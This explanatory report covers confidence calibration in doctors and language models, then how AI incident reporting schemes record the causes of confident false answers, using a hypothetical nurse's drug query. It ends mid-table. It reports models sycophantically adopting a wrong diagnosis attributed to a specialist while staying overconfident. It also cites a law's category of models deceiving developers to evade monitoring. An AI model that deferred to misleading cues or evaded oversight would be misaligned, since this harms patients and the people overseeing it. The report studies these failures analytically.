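In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) had Dutch medical interns diagnose 20 chest X-rays. The first group got no feedback, the second learned whether each answer was right, and the third also got an explanation. All three groups then diagnosed 10 new X-rays without feedback.

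| Feedback during training | Accuracy | Confidence | Share of variation in accuracy that confidence explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 57% | 5% |
| Right or wrong | 65% | 64% | 12% |
| Right or wrong, with explanation | 68% | 64% | 19% |

Feedback removed the interns' average overconfidence, but mostly by making them better at reading X-rays. Staal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the interns also became better judges of their own answers. On difficult X-rays, confidence explained only 1% to 2% of the variation in accuracy in every group, although the test included two such X-rays.

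In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues (2021) used only harder cases. They gave 69 trainee general practitioners 12 written cases and showed half of the trainees the correct diagnosis after each one. The trainees got about 42% of the cases right, and this feedback did not improve their calibration. Those who received it became more underconfident about their correct diagnoses, perhaps because seeing their mistakes made them more cautious in general.

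An earlier experiment by Nederhand and colleagues did find that feedback improved calibration, but it used easy cases. Kuhn and colleagues point out that doctors who learn they are nearly always right can become better calibrated just by always giving high confidence ratings. Feedback may therefore correct a doctor's general level of confidence without helping them recognise which diagnoses are wrong. Kuhn and colleagues suggest that feedback on the diagnostic process as well as the final answer could help with this, but their experiment did not test it.

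### Four ways to measure a model's confidence

An investigator can measure a doctor's confidence only by asking or observing the doctor. For a model, the investigator can use at least four possible signals of confidence, which can conflict.

| Signal | How to obtain it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Read the wording of the answer, or ask for a number | Usually too high |
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gave to the words of its answer | Reflects the choice of words as well as the facts, and many products don't provide it |
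| Consistency | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | Misses an error that the model repeats every time |
| Internal signals | Train a classifier on the model's activations | Requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong |

The nurse normally sees only the confidence stated in a model's answer. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are mostly overconfident when they express their confidence in words or numbers. It also reports that training on human feedback made the answer probabilities of GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, less well calibrated.

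A model's stated confidence can also depend on the rating scale. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) used meta-d′ to study this effect. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey that covers this research, reports that more than 75% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three values, and that a scale from 0 to 20 consistently made the ratings more informative. A hospital that changed the scale could therefore record different confidence levels for the same model on the same questions.

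Some evidence suggests that, in medicine, the consistency of a model's answers is a better guide to their accuracy than its stated confidence. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* (Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı, 2026) cites a study by Savage and colleagues in which models' stated confidence overestimated their accuracy on open questions about diagnosis and treatment. Agreement across repeated answers generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did.

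Token probabilities can also be useful. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* ranked four models by how much information these probabilities carried about whether an answer was right. This ranking matched the ranking by how much each model gained from withholding its least confident answers. Two rankings of four models would match by chance about once in 24 times, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. For all four models, the probabilities were least informative on science and technology questions.

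Even when a model's confidence tracks accuracy, it may mostly reflect how hard a question looks in general, not how likely that particular model is to get it right. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) found that one model's estimate of a question's difficulty predicted other models' performance about as well as its own. A model may therefore give low confidence on any hard-looking question and high confidence on an easy-looking one that it happens to get wrong. Asking a second model for its confidence might then add little.

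### Results on recent models

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, described earlier, also measured calibration on the answers that 14 models gave without hedging. The researchers ran the tests in August 2026 with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.14 for Claude 5 Sonnet to 0.74 for Gemma 4 31B, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.37 and DeepSeek V4 at 0.55.

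Models that admitted doubt more often were not reliably better calibrated. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined or hedged most often, on 86% of the questions, but was badly overconfident when it did answer, with a calibration error of 0.42. GPT-5.4-mini declined or hedged on only 28%, yet had the second-lowest calibration error.

These figures would be a misleading guide to everyday use, for the same reason as those from Meyer's harder cases. Half of the questions asked about invented names or values missing from a document, so any unhedged answer was wrong, and the calibration error on those questions equalled the model's average confidence. Calibration errors would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, which models often answer correctly.

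An average over many questions can also hide failures on particular tasks. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), the confidence of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, tracked its accuracy moderately well on one task (a rank correlation of 0.55). On another task, the model gave a confidence of 100 for eleven of twelve facts and 95 for the twelfth, whether or not it was right.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) describes a similar problem in a pilot study that resembles the French one. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, read invented cases and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and memory problems caused by depression. It was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall by about 15 percentage points. Its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an AUROC2 of 0.876.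 But when the evidence moderately favoured Alzheimer-type decline and some findings pointed to depression, it got only four of nine answers right while reporting 72.8% confidence.

Those nine answers came from only three cases, each presented in three formats, so the size of this failure is uncertain. But a hospital that tested only average calibration would have concluded that the model was too cautious. Nazzal also compared other GPT models and found that the confidence of newer or stronger ones did not necessarily distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better, so a hospital can't infer good confidence estimates from high accuracy.

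### When an authority suggests the wrong answer

Geduk and colleagues tested how misleading suggestions affect models' confidence. In March 2026, they gave 200 cases of mouth and jaw disease to five models: ChatGPT-5.3, Gemini 3, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model saw three versions of every case, in separate sessions. One version was neutral, one added that the finding was thought to be associated with a particular wrong diagnosis, and one attributed that diagnosis to a specialist radiologist. The models gave a diagnosis, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a short explanation.

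| | Neutral | Misleading suggestion | Suggestion from a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.8% | 47.8% | 35.5% |
| Average confidence | 89.6% | 78.0% | 76.7% |
| Overconfidence | 30.8 points | 30.2 points | 41.2 points |
| Confidence when right minus when wrong | 3.5 points | 4.9 points | −0.4 points |
| Brier score | 0.323 | 0.324 | 0.408 |

Compared with the neutral version, a suggestion attributed to a specialist cut accuracy by 23.3 points but confidence by only 12.9. Most of the fall in confidence came with the unattributed suggestion. Attributing it to a specialist lowered accuracy by another 12.3 points but confidence by only 1.3.

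It also removed what little discrimination there had been, since the remaining difference in confidence between right and wrong answers could easily be due to chance. The difference in the neutral version was 3.5 points, similar to the French doctors' 4 points, although the tasks and scales differed. All three Brier scores were worse than the 0.25 a model would get by reporting 50% every time.

A radiologist's opinion is evidence, but if it conflicts with the image or description, the conflict should lower the model's confidence in whichever diagnosis it gives. A confident answer that repeats a colleague's mistake may be especially likely to mislead users, because it can look like independent confirmation.

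Geduk and colleagues wrote the cases in Turkish, recorded one answer per version and left the models' search and extended reasoning off, so other settings could give different figures. The main comparison is still sound, because the cases and the wrong diagnosis stayed the same and only the framing changed.

### Is overconfidence a cause of error or a property of it?

Berner and Graber argue in *Overconfidence as a cause of diagnostic error in medicine* (2008) that doctors underestimate how often they are wrong and that this contributes to errors. The proposed mechanism is that a confident doctor stops looking for more evidence. Consistent with this, Meyer found that more confident internists asked for fewer additional tests. Aiyer and colleagues found that confidence also predicts other decisions, including referrals and prescriptions.

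Confidence in a wrong diagnosis may explain why a doctor didn't correct it, but can't explain why the doctor thought of the wrong disease. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, describe an older experiment by Oskamp in which clinicians received information about one patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially at each stage, while their accuracy improved only modestly. A doctor in that position could feel ready to stop looking long before the evidence justified it.

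To show that overconfidence causes errors, researchers would have to change doctors' confidence without changing the evidence, then see whether the doctors searched further and made fewer mistakes. Kuhn's experiment did part of this by accident, because feedback made the trainees less confident in their correct diagnoses. Their overall accuracy was almost the same as the other group's (0.43 compared with 0.42), but they could not order tests or consult a colleague, so any extra doubt had little chance to help.

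Making all doctors less confident about every diagnosis can also do harm. Friedman warned that a doctor who seeks help with a correct diagnosis may receive advice that overturns it.

The order of events is often easier to establish for a model. In the radiology study, the prompt asked for the diagnosis first and the confidence second, so the stated confidence could not have caused the diagnosis. But it could affect what happens next. If the hospital's software searched a drug database only when the assistant reported less than 90% confidence, an overconfident answer would prevent the search that might have corrected it.

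A confident tone can affect the nurse in the same way, by removing her cue to check. A reader's own judgment may not make up for this. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 68 German medical students to diagnose three written cases with or without ChatGPT-4o, an older model. Students who used it chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. But when the model's leading suggestion was wrong, they accepted it and gave a wrong diagnosis in 8 of 29 instances.

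Without the model, more confident students were more likely to be right. With it, the students' average confidence was within 7 points of their accuracy, but their confidence in a diagnosis no longer predicted whether it was correct. They had good calibration but little or no discrimination, like a version of Doctor A with the right average confidence. The estimate of discrimination is imprecise because the students made few errors with the model's help.

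Two students did catch a mistake when the model suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a childhood disease, for a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. The patient's age, which was given in the case, prompted them to ask the model about the age limit for the disease, and they kept their original, correct diagnosis. The nurse might have no such clue about two unfamiliar drugs. Roemer and colleagues did not vary how confident the model sounded, so we can't tell from their trial how many of the eight mistakes a more doubtful answer would have prevented.

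Overconfidence is therefore best treated as a property of an answer. It can cause harm when a person or program uses the stated confidence to decide whether to look further.

### Why confidence needs its own field

Overconfidence can accompany missing knowledge, guessing or a failed search. A model may state a guess flatly or with a warning, and it may do the same with an answer based on the wrong page. If a review form listed overconfidence alongside these causes and allowed only one choice, reviewers would have to leave out a cause whenever two applied, as they would with Graber's mixed cases.

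Recording confidence in a separate field avoids that problem. It also distinguishes the two fixes described earlier, repairing the search and training the assistant to report when the search fails.

Another reason not to label a single error as overconfident is that even a well-calibrated model will be wrong one time in ten when it is 90% sure. Measuring calibration requires many answers, including correct ones. In a database of errors alone, accuracy is zero, so a model that expresses any confidence will look overconfident. A hospital that wants to measure calibration must therefore also record confidence for a sample of correct answers.

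An engineer can use a confidence field to select all the confident errors and then sort them by cause. This answers the best argument for a separate category, which is that some fixes target confident errors as a group. For example, Kim's invitation to admit doubt worked without anyone knowing why the model had gone wrong.

The confidence field should record the confidence that the user saw, since that is what could have prompted a check. For the nurse's question, the entry might be "flat statement, no number shown". Token probabilities and the results of asking the same question repeatedly belong in separate entries. The record should also note the scale used for any number and whether the user had suggested an answer, since both can change a model's stated confidence.

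Software can log most of this automatically for a model, but someone has to ask a doctor how confident they are when they make the diagnosis. A doctor who later learns that the patient had a ruptured appendix may not accurately remember how sure they were that it was a urinary tract infection.

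## What do AI incident reporting schemes record about cause?

An incident scheme is a law, template or database that defines reportable AI incidents and the fields people use to describe them. Suppose the nurse gives both drugs because the assistant called them safe, and the patient is seriously harmed. A report could explain how the answer led to the harm and why the assistant gave a false answer. A regulator needs the first explanation to know that the AI was involved, and an engineer needs the second to choose a fix. Most schemes record something about how the answer led to harm, but they vary widely in what they record about why it was false.

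### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. Lawmakers amended it in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the new text. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
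- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A confident false answer is therefore not a serious incident in itself, and neither is one that a pharmacist catches in time. The Act does not define "incident" as a separate term. The European Commission (2025) confirms in its draft guidance that the Act contains no duty to report ordinary incidents.

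When serious harm does follow, the definition of a serious incident is broad. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft guidance treats misclassification as a malfunction. It also applies a "but for" test, under which a system caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. One example of an indirect cause is an incorrect analysis of a medical image that leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a death that followed the assistant's answer could be a serious incident even though the nurse made the final decision.

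### Reporting and investigation under Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to a national regulator. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. It must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one.

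The reporting deadline is normally 15 days after the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident. It falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

A causal link between the system and the harm triggers a report under Article 73. The provider does not need to know before reporting whether its assistant guessed, failed to recall a fact or read the wrong page. That is a question for the investigation, which the provider must carry out "without delay" after reporting, along with a risk assessment and corrective action. The article does not list causes for the provider to choose from.

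It does protect some of the evidence. A provider must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. That could preserve the version of the assistant that answered the nurse. Regulators can also obtain a high-risk system's documentation and training data, and its source code if other checks are not enough.

Some reports go to the European Commission's AI Office. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July amendments gave the office sole responsibility for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. The office can order the companies it supervises to keep data and documents, which could preserve prompts and logs they might otherwise delete.

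The form for these reports is not yet final. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* (2025) describes a draft with five sections, beginning with administrative information and data about the system. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it published only a draft that September. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that the final version had still not been published in late July 2026.

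### When Article 73 would cover a false answer

An ordinary confident false output is not reportable under Article 73. Even one that causes a patient's death is often not reportable, because of the rules on which systems count as high-risk and an exception for medical devices.

If the nurse's assistant is legally a medical device, it may be high-risk. But for medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to a patient's health falls under the separate reporting rules for devices.

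If the assistant is not a device, it is high-risk only if its use is listed in an annex to the Act. Those uses include sorting emergency patients by urgency and deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, but not answering a nurse's questions about drugs. A false output from an emergency triage system that is not a device could be reportable if it led to a death. A false output from a benefits system could also be reportable if it wrongly declared a claimant ineligible and the error breached the claimant's fundamental rights.

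The duty to report under Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendments did not list it among the postponed provisions. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the duty seems to cover almost no systems. According to Orrick, systems already on the market when the rules for listed uses begin will generally be covered only if they later change substantially.

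### A separate duty for the most capable models

Article 55 of the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) notes that the draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover this duty. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission issued a reporting template for models with systemic risk that November.

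The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which many developers use to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, covers technical causes in more detail than Article 73. Signatories agree to report the chain of events, the model involved and the resulting harm, and to provide a root cause analysis. This analysis describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards.

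Such a report about the nurse's assistant could include the prompt and the false answer. But a confident false output would be reportable only if it led to serious harm. If the patient died and the assistant ran on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer could have to report the death even though the hospital's product was not high-risk. The developer would first have to learn of the death, and the hospital or vendor may hold most of the relevant records.

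### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the largest "frontier" models. They must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

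- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- developers lose control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of several specified ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

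An ordinary confident false output is not reportable under SB 53, even if a patient dies. A false answer that harmed 60 patients in different hospitals would probably not qualify either, because mistaken medical advice is not one of the kinds of conduct the law specifies. The law's fourth category comes closest to covering false statements, but it concerns models that deceive their own developers.

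Developers and members of the public can submit incident reports under SB 53. A report contains the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could explain the technical cause in the description, but the law does not require a separate entry for it.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027 and are aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. In New York, developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and the Illinois law is similar (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). An ordinary confident false output would not be reportable in New York, and very probably not in Illinois.

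### Reports about medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a much older reporting scheme for medical devices, which covers AI software that legally counts as a device. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if it happened again, so the scheme includes some near misses. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries too, while clinicians and patients can report voluntarily.

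The form has fields for what happened, the effect on the patient, the device and who was operating it. Manufacturers also add standard codes, which the FDA and regulators in other countries both use. One set describes the observed problem, such as an incorrect result. Others describe how the manufacturer investigated, what it found and what it concluded. The manufacturer might conclude that the problem came from the device's design or from the user, or that it could not establish a cause.

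These codes record the observed problem separately from its cause, much as medical researchers distinguish a missed diagnosis from the reasons for it. A manufacturer can report an incorrect result immediately and add the cause later. The standard form has no field for how certain the result sounded, although a reporter could mention it in the description.

A false answer about two drugs could therefore be reportable if the assistant is a device and the error caused serious harm, or would be likely to cause it if the error recurred. But US law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. An assistant that displays its sources may qualify, and its errors would then fall outside the mandatory scheme. The EU's rules for medical devices, which cover the health harms excluded from Article 73, use the same international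 codes.

### The OECD's 29 fields

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has designed a template that governments can adapt for reporting AI incidents. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible fields from four existing resources, including a portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the resources and added 19 others.

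Only seven of the template's 29 fields are mandatory. They cover the title, description, supporting material, details of the person reporting, severity, type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The date and the system's name are optional. Anyone can complete the template, including a user, someone affected by the incident or an employee of the developer.

The main entry on cause is the field for the system's role, where reporters can choose more than one category or add their own.

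| Relationship to the incident | Example from the OECD |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | A self-driving car misreads road signals and causes a collision |
| Contributing factor | A traffic system adds to congestion during an emergency |
| Failure to act | A fraud detector does not flag suspicious transactions |
| Overreliance or intentional misuse | A doctor accepts a wrong treatment suggested by a diagnostic tool |
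| Human error | A data scientist trains a model on flawed data |
| Failure to comply with the law | A system violates users' privacy rights |

The medical example appears under overreliance, although the tool's suggestion was wrong and the OECD's description of a direct cause includes "erroneous output". A reporter could reasonably select both for this example and for the nurse's case. Flawed training data appears under human error because a person chose the data, though an engineer might call it a technical cause.

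More technical detail goes in optional fields. A reporter can tick a box to link the incident to the training data, the model or the interaction of several AI systems, and add a short explanation. Other fields record the system's version, its task, how much autonomy it had and the steps needed to reproduce the incident. The field for reproduction steps would suit a false answer. But a reporter such as a nurse is unlikely to know whether the training data caused the incident, and Perset and colleagues acknowledge that authorities may need further guidelines to collect causes from people with privileged access.

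The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a hazard as one that could plausibly lead to harm. Someone could therefore use the template to report a dangerous false answer that nobody acted on, though the template does not require anyone to do so.

### CSET's components for mandatory reports

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed another template. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) compares existing AI databases with incident reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity, then lists components for governments to use in mandatory schemes. The list covers near misses, so the event would still be reportable if a pharmacist stopped the nurse in time.

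The template's "mechanism of harm" component separates technical factors from other factors. Technical factors include system failures, vulnerabilities and model drift (changes in a model's performance over time). The other factors include weak governance, mistaken use and deliberate abuse. Dixon and Frase want reporters to record the two groups separately, to distinguish intentional from unintentional harm and to learn more about how people and AI systems interact. They accept that both groups can contribute to one incident, as system and cognitive causes did in 46 of Graber's 100 diagnostic errors.

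They leave the exact options to regulators. A form might offer a list of technical factors, such as biased training data or poor data quality, and space for an explanation. It would also include documents describing the system, model and data, along with the system's purpose, the sector and any existing safeguards. A hospital could record that its assistant was supposed to check a drug database, which would help an engineer see whether that check had failed.

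The template describes severity in unusual detail, with seven factors that include how long the harm lasted, how many people were exposed and whether anyone could remedy the harm. It has no component for the model's expressed confidence. Dixon and Frase accept that some information won't be available when someone first reports an incident, and CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate further.

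### What the AI Incident Database records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents that editors compile mostly from news stories, legal claims and other public documents. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues define an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". A confident false output could qualify if it nearly harmed someone, but the editors would first have to learn of it, and newspapers would probably never report a mistake that a nurse and pharmacist corrected.

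At the time of the study, the database held more than 750 incidents. Annotators can describe an incident with several taxonomies, each with its own fields.

CSET's harm taxonomy is meant to record who or what suffered harm and in what setting, not to explain a technical failure. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* describes the taxonomy as covering the harms, people and organisations, technologies and circumstances involved. Perset and colleagues count 70 fields in it. Annotators distinguish tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. They also separate harms that occurred from near misses and from problems that could cause harm later.

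Annotators had applied it to 214 incidents when Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database. They disagreed less often after the developers improved the definitions and examples, but some disagreement remained, partly because the annotators had different experiences.

CSET researchers separately used cases from the database to identify six mechanisms of harm. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* divides these into intentional mechanisms, such as misuse and cyberattacks, and unintentional ones, such as AI failures. An assistant's mistake about two drugs would normally fall under AI failure, which covers many different technical faults.

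**The MIT fields** come from the AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks compiled at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* names four:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Risk domain | The subject of the risk, such as misinformation or discrimination |
| Entity | Whether a human, an AI or something else was responsible |
| Intent | Whether the outcome was intentional, unintentional or other |
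| Timing | Whether the risk arose before deployment, after it or at another time |

The last three form what MIT calls a "causal taxonomy". They record who or what was responsible, whether the result was intended and when the risk arose. They do not record the mechanism, so an error by an assistant that had never learned about a drug interaction could have the same entries as an error by one that retrieved the wrong page.

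The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy tries to identify technical causes. An annotator reads the public reports about an incident and labels the system's goal, the technology it used and the technical failure that led to harm. The annotator adds the passage that supports each label and can explain the reasoning. Each label is also marked "known", meaning almost certain, or "potential", meaning probable (AI Incident Database, *GMF*). These "confidence modifiers" describe how sure the annotator is, not how confident the AI sounded.

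| Most common "known" failures | Incidents | Most common "potential" failures | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation failure | 68 | Limited dataset | 26 |
| Unsafe exposure or access | 47 | Distributional bias | 25 |
| Lack of transparency | 42 | Generalisation failure | 24 |
| Distributional bias | 39 | Incomplete data attribute capture | 20 |
| Misinformation generation hazard | 36 | Underfitting | 15 |

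A generalisation failure occurs when a system performs badly on cases unlike those in its training data. The label in the table closest to a confident false output is "misinformation generation hazard", though it describes what a system may produce more than why. Many annotated incidents involve other kinds of AI. Autonomous driving is the most common known goal, with 37 incidents, while chatbots account for 18.

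When Paeth and colleagues wrote, about a quarter of the database (188 incidents) had GMF labels. The taxonomy does not suit incidents in which the system worked as designed, such as a person deliberately making a deepfake. For the rest, annotators often have to infer a cause without seeing the model, its inputs or its logs. Paeth and colleagues point out that even a mandatory scheme would not fully solve this problem, because developers may not have kept the right records and customers can change how a system works.

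The database's editors also note that errors in widely used models can affect thousands of people, and that entering each case separately would fill the database with near-duplicates. They have proposed grouping cases as "variants" when the cases involve the same systems, similar harms and the same causative factors. To apply that rule to two false drug answers, an editor would need to know whether they had the same cause, which a news story may not reveal.

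### Confabulation as a risk category

NIST's 2024 framework lists confabulation, which it defines broadly, as one of 12 risks of generative AI. This is the most direct official category for confident false outputs because the definition includes confidence. But the category is for assessing risks and the framework is voluntary, so confabulations are not reportable to NIST.

NIST attributes confabulation to the way generative models produce text that resembles the statistical patterns in their training data. This explanation applies to the whole category, so if an organisation used "confabulation" as a label in its incident records, it would need further fields to record the cause of a particular answer.

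### The schemes compared

In the table, "system context" means the circumstances around the model, including the product, its users and its safeguards. "No field" means the scheme has no dedicated entry for the information, although a reporter might still include it in a general description.

| Scheme | Harm | Technical cause | System context | Model's expressed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
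| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | Investigated after the report; no set categories | Some system data in the draft template | No field in the Act |
| EU code for models with systemic risk | Yes | Yes, in a root cause analysis | Yes, including inputs and safeguards | No field |
| SB 53 and similar state laws | In the description | No field | Internal use only | No field |
| FDA device reports | Yes | Yes, coded after investigation | Device and operator | No field |
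| OECD framework | Yes, mandatory | Optional | Mostly optional | No field |
| CSET key components | Yes | Yes, as technical factors | Yes | No field |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Yes | No field | Yes | No field |
| MIT fields | Broad risk domain only | No field | Timing only | No field |
| GMF taxonomy | No field | Yes, inferred from public reports | Goal and technology | No field |

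## Do AI incident categories separate causes that need different fixes?

Most AI incident schemes sort events mainly by the harm that followed, but events with the same harm can need different fixes. Suppose six hospitals each report that an AI assistant said, without hedging, that two drugs were safe to combine when they were dangerous together, and that a patient was seriously harmed after a nurse gave both. The reports look alike, but each assistant made the error for a different reason.

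| Cause | What happened | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| New interaction | Researchers discovered the interaction after the model's training ended | Make the assistant check a current drug database |
| Misleading wording | The model has learned the interaction, but the nurse's phrasing leads it to the wrong answer | Ask the question in several wordings, or let the model reason before it answers |
| Agreement with the nurse | The nurse wrote that the drugs were surely fine together, and the model agreed | Remove the opinion from the question, and stop rewarding agreement in training |
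| Old leaflet | The search returned a leaflet that predates the warning | Replace the leaflet and delete outdated copies |
| Cut warning | The assistant wrote that the drugs are safe together except in kidney disease, which this patient has, and the screen cut off the exception | Display the whole answer |
| Rewarded guess | The model had learned too little about the drugs to know, and its training had rewarded guesses | Permit "I don't know", and change the reward |

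A hospital that picked the wrong fix could spend a lot for little benefit. For example, a better drug database would not fix a screen that hides warnings, and redesigning the screen would address only one of the six causes.

### The six cases under three schemes

The first two schemes are the EU AI Act's list of serious outcomes and the MIT fields for entity, intent and timing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) presents a third scheme for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Much of it also fits a simple assistant.

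Ezell and colleagues borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes back from the final mistake to the conditions behind it. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are the fixed parts of the AI system: its training data, the feedback and learning methods used in training, the developer's standing instructions, and the "scaffolding", or code that connects the model to users and tools.
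- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular use, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or outdated information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent notices, interprets, decides or acts. The name does not imply a human-like mind.

"System" means something different here than in Graber's scheme. A hospital's failure to replace an old leaflet would be a system cause in Graber's scheme but a contextual factor in Ezell's.

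The table codes each case by its main cause. The MIT entries describe the event that misled the nurse, not its distant origins.

| Cause | EU AI Act outcome | MIT fields | Ezell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New interaction | Serious harm to health | AI, unintentional, after deployment | System: training data |
| Misleading wording | Serious harm to health | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Cognitive: understanding |
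| Agreement with the nurse | Serious harm to health | AI, unintentional, after deployment | System: feedback |
| Old leaflet | Serious harm to health | AI, unintentional, after deployment | Contextual: information |
| Cut warning | Serious harm to health | Human, unintentional, after deployment | System: scaffolding |
| Rewarded guess | Serious harm to health | AI, unintentional, after deployment | System: learning methods |

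Under the EU definition, all six cases are indistinguishable. The MIT fields separate only the cut warning from the others, and even that depends on the annotator. An annotator who traced the guess back to training might enter "before deployment", and one who blamed the staff member in charge of the leaflets might enter "human".

Ezell's scheme separates all six cases, but only at its finer level. An investigator who recorded just the three main groups would label four of the cases "system", although each needs a different fix: a database, different ratings in training, a new screen or a new reward. A form that records causes this broadly may therefore not help anyone choose a fix.

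A proposal for telecoms and energy networks has the same weakness. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, compared the basic fields of the AI Incident Database with those of the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection. Neither had a field for an incident's cause, its severity or the version of the AI system. They propose adding all three, but their list of causes has only four entries, one of which covers both design flaws and oversight errors. If a hospital used that list, it could classify the missing database check, the cut warning and the rewarded guess all as design flaws.

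The neat result for Ezell's scheme also depends on entering only one factor per case. Ezell and colleagues treat cognitive errors as the last link in a chain that starts with system and contextual factors, so most of the six cases would have at least two entries. They accept that some factors, such as a badly specified reward, could go in more than one group. They illustrate the scheme with a single security flaw and do not measure whether two investigators would code it the same way. Reviewers agreed poorly on cognitive biases in medicine, so someone should test agreement between investigators before a regulator adopts the scheme.

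Some of the causes also occur together. If a model gives a false answer about a drug interaction discovered last month, it lacked the fact because the discovery was too recent, but it may have answered anyway because its training rewarded guessing. A database check would correct this answer, and changing the reward could reduce false answers about other subjects the model knows little about. An investigator who had to choose one cause would miss one of these fixes.

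*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes how insurers could cover AI agents, argues that a report which says only "the chatbot hallucinated" hides causes as different as poisoned training data, a hostile prompt and flawed developer instructions. It recommends that insurers ask for information on all three of Ezell's groups and on the organisational decisions behind the technical failure.

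### Evidence that would tell the causes apart

The nurse's account alone would rarely establish the cause. An investigator also needs records of the inputs and outputs of each part of the product, and a way to rerun the question.

| Suspected cause | Records to check | What to change in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| New interaction | Model version, end date of its training data, date of the first warning | Add a current page about the drugs |
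| Misleading wording | The exact prompt | Reword the question without adding a hint |
| Agreement with the nurse | The exact prompt and earlier conversation | Remove the nurse's opinion, then reverse it |
| Old leaflet | Retrieved documents and tool logs | Swap in the current leaflet |
| Cut warning | The model's full output and the text on the screen | Nothing; comparing the two is enough |
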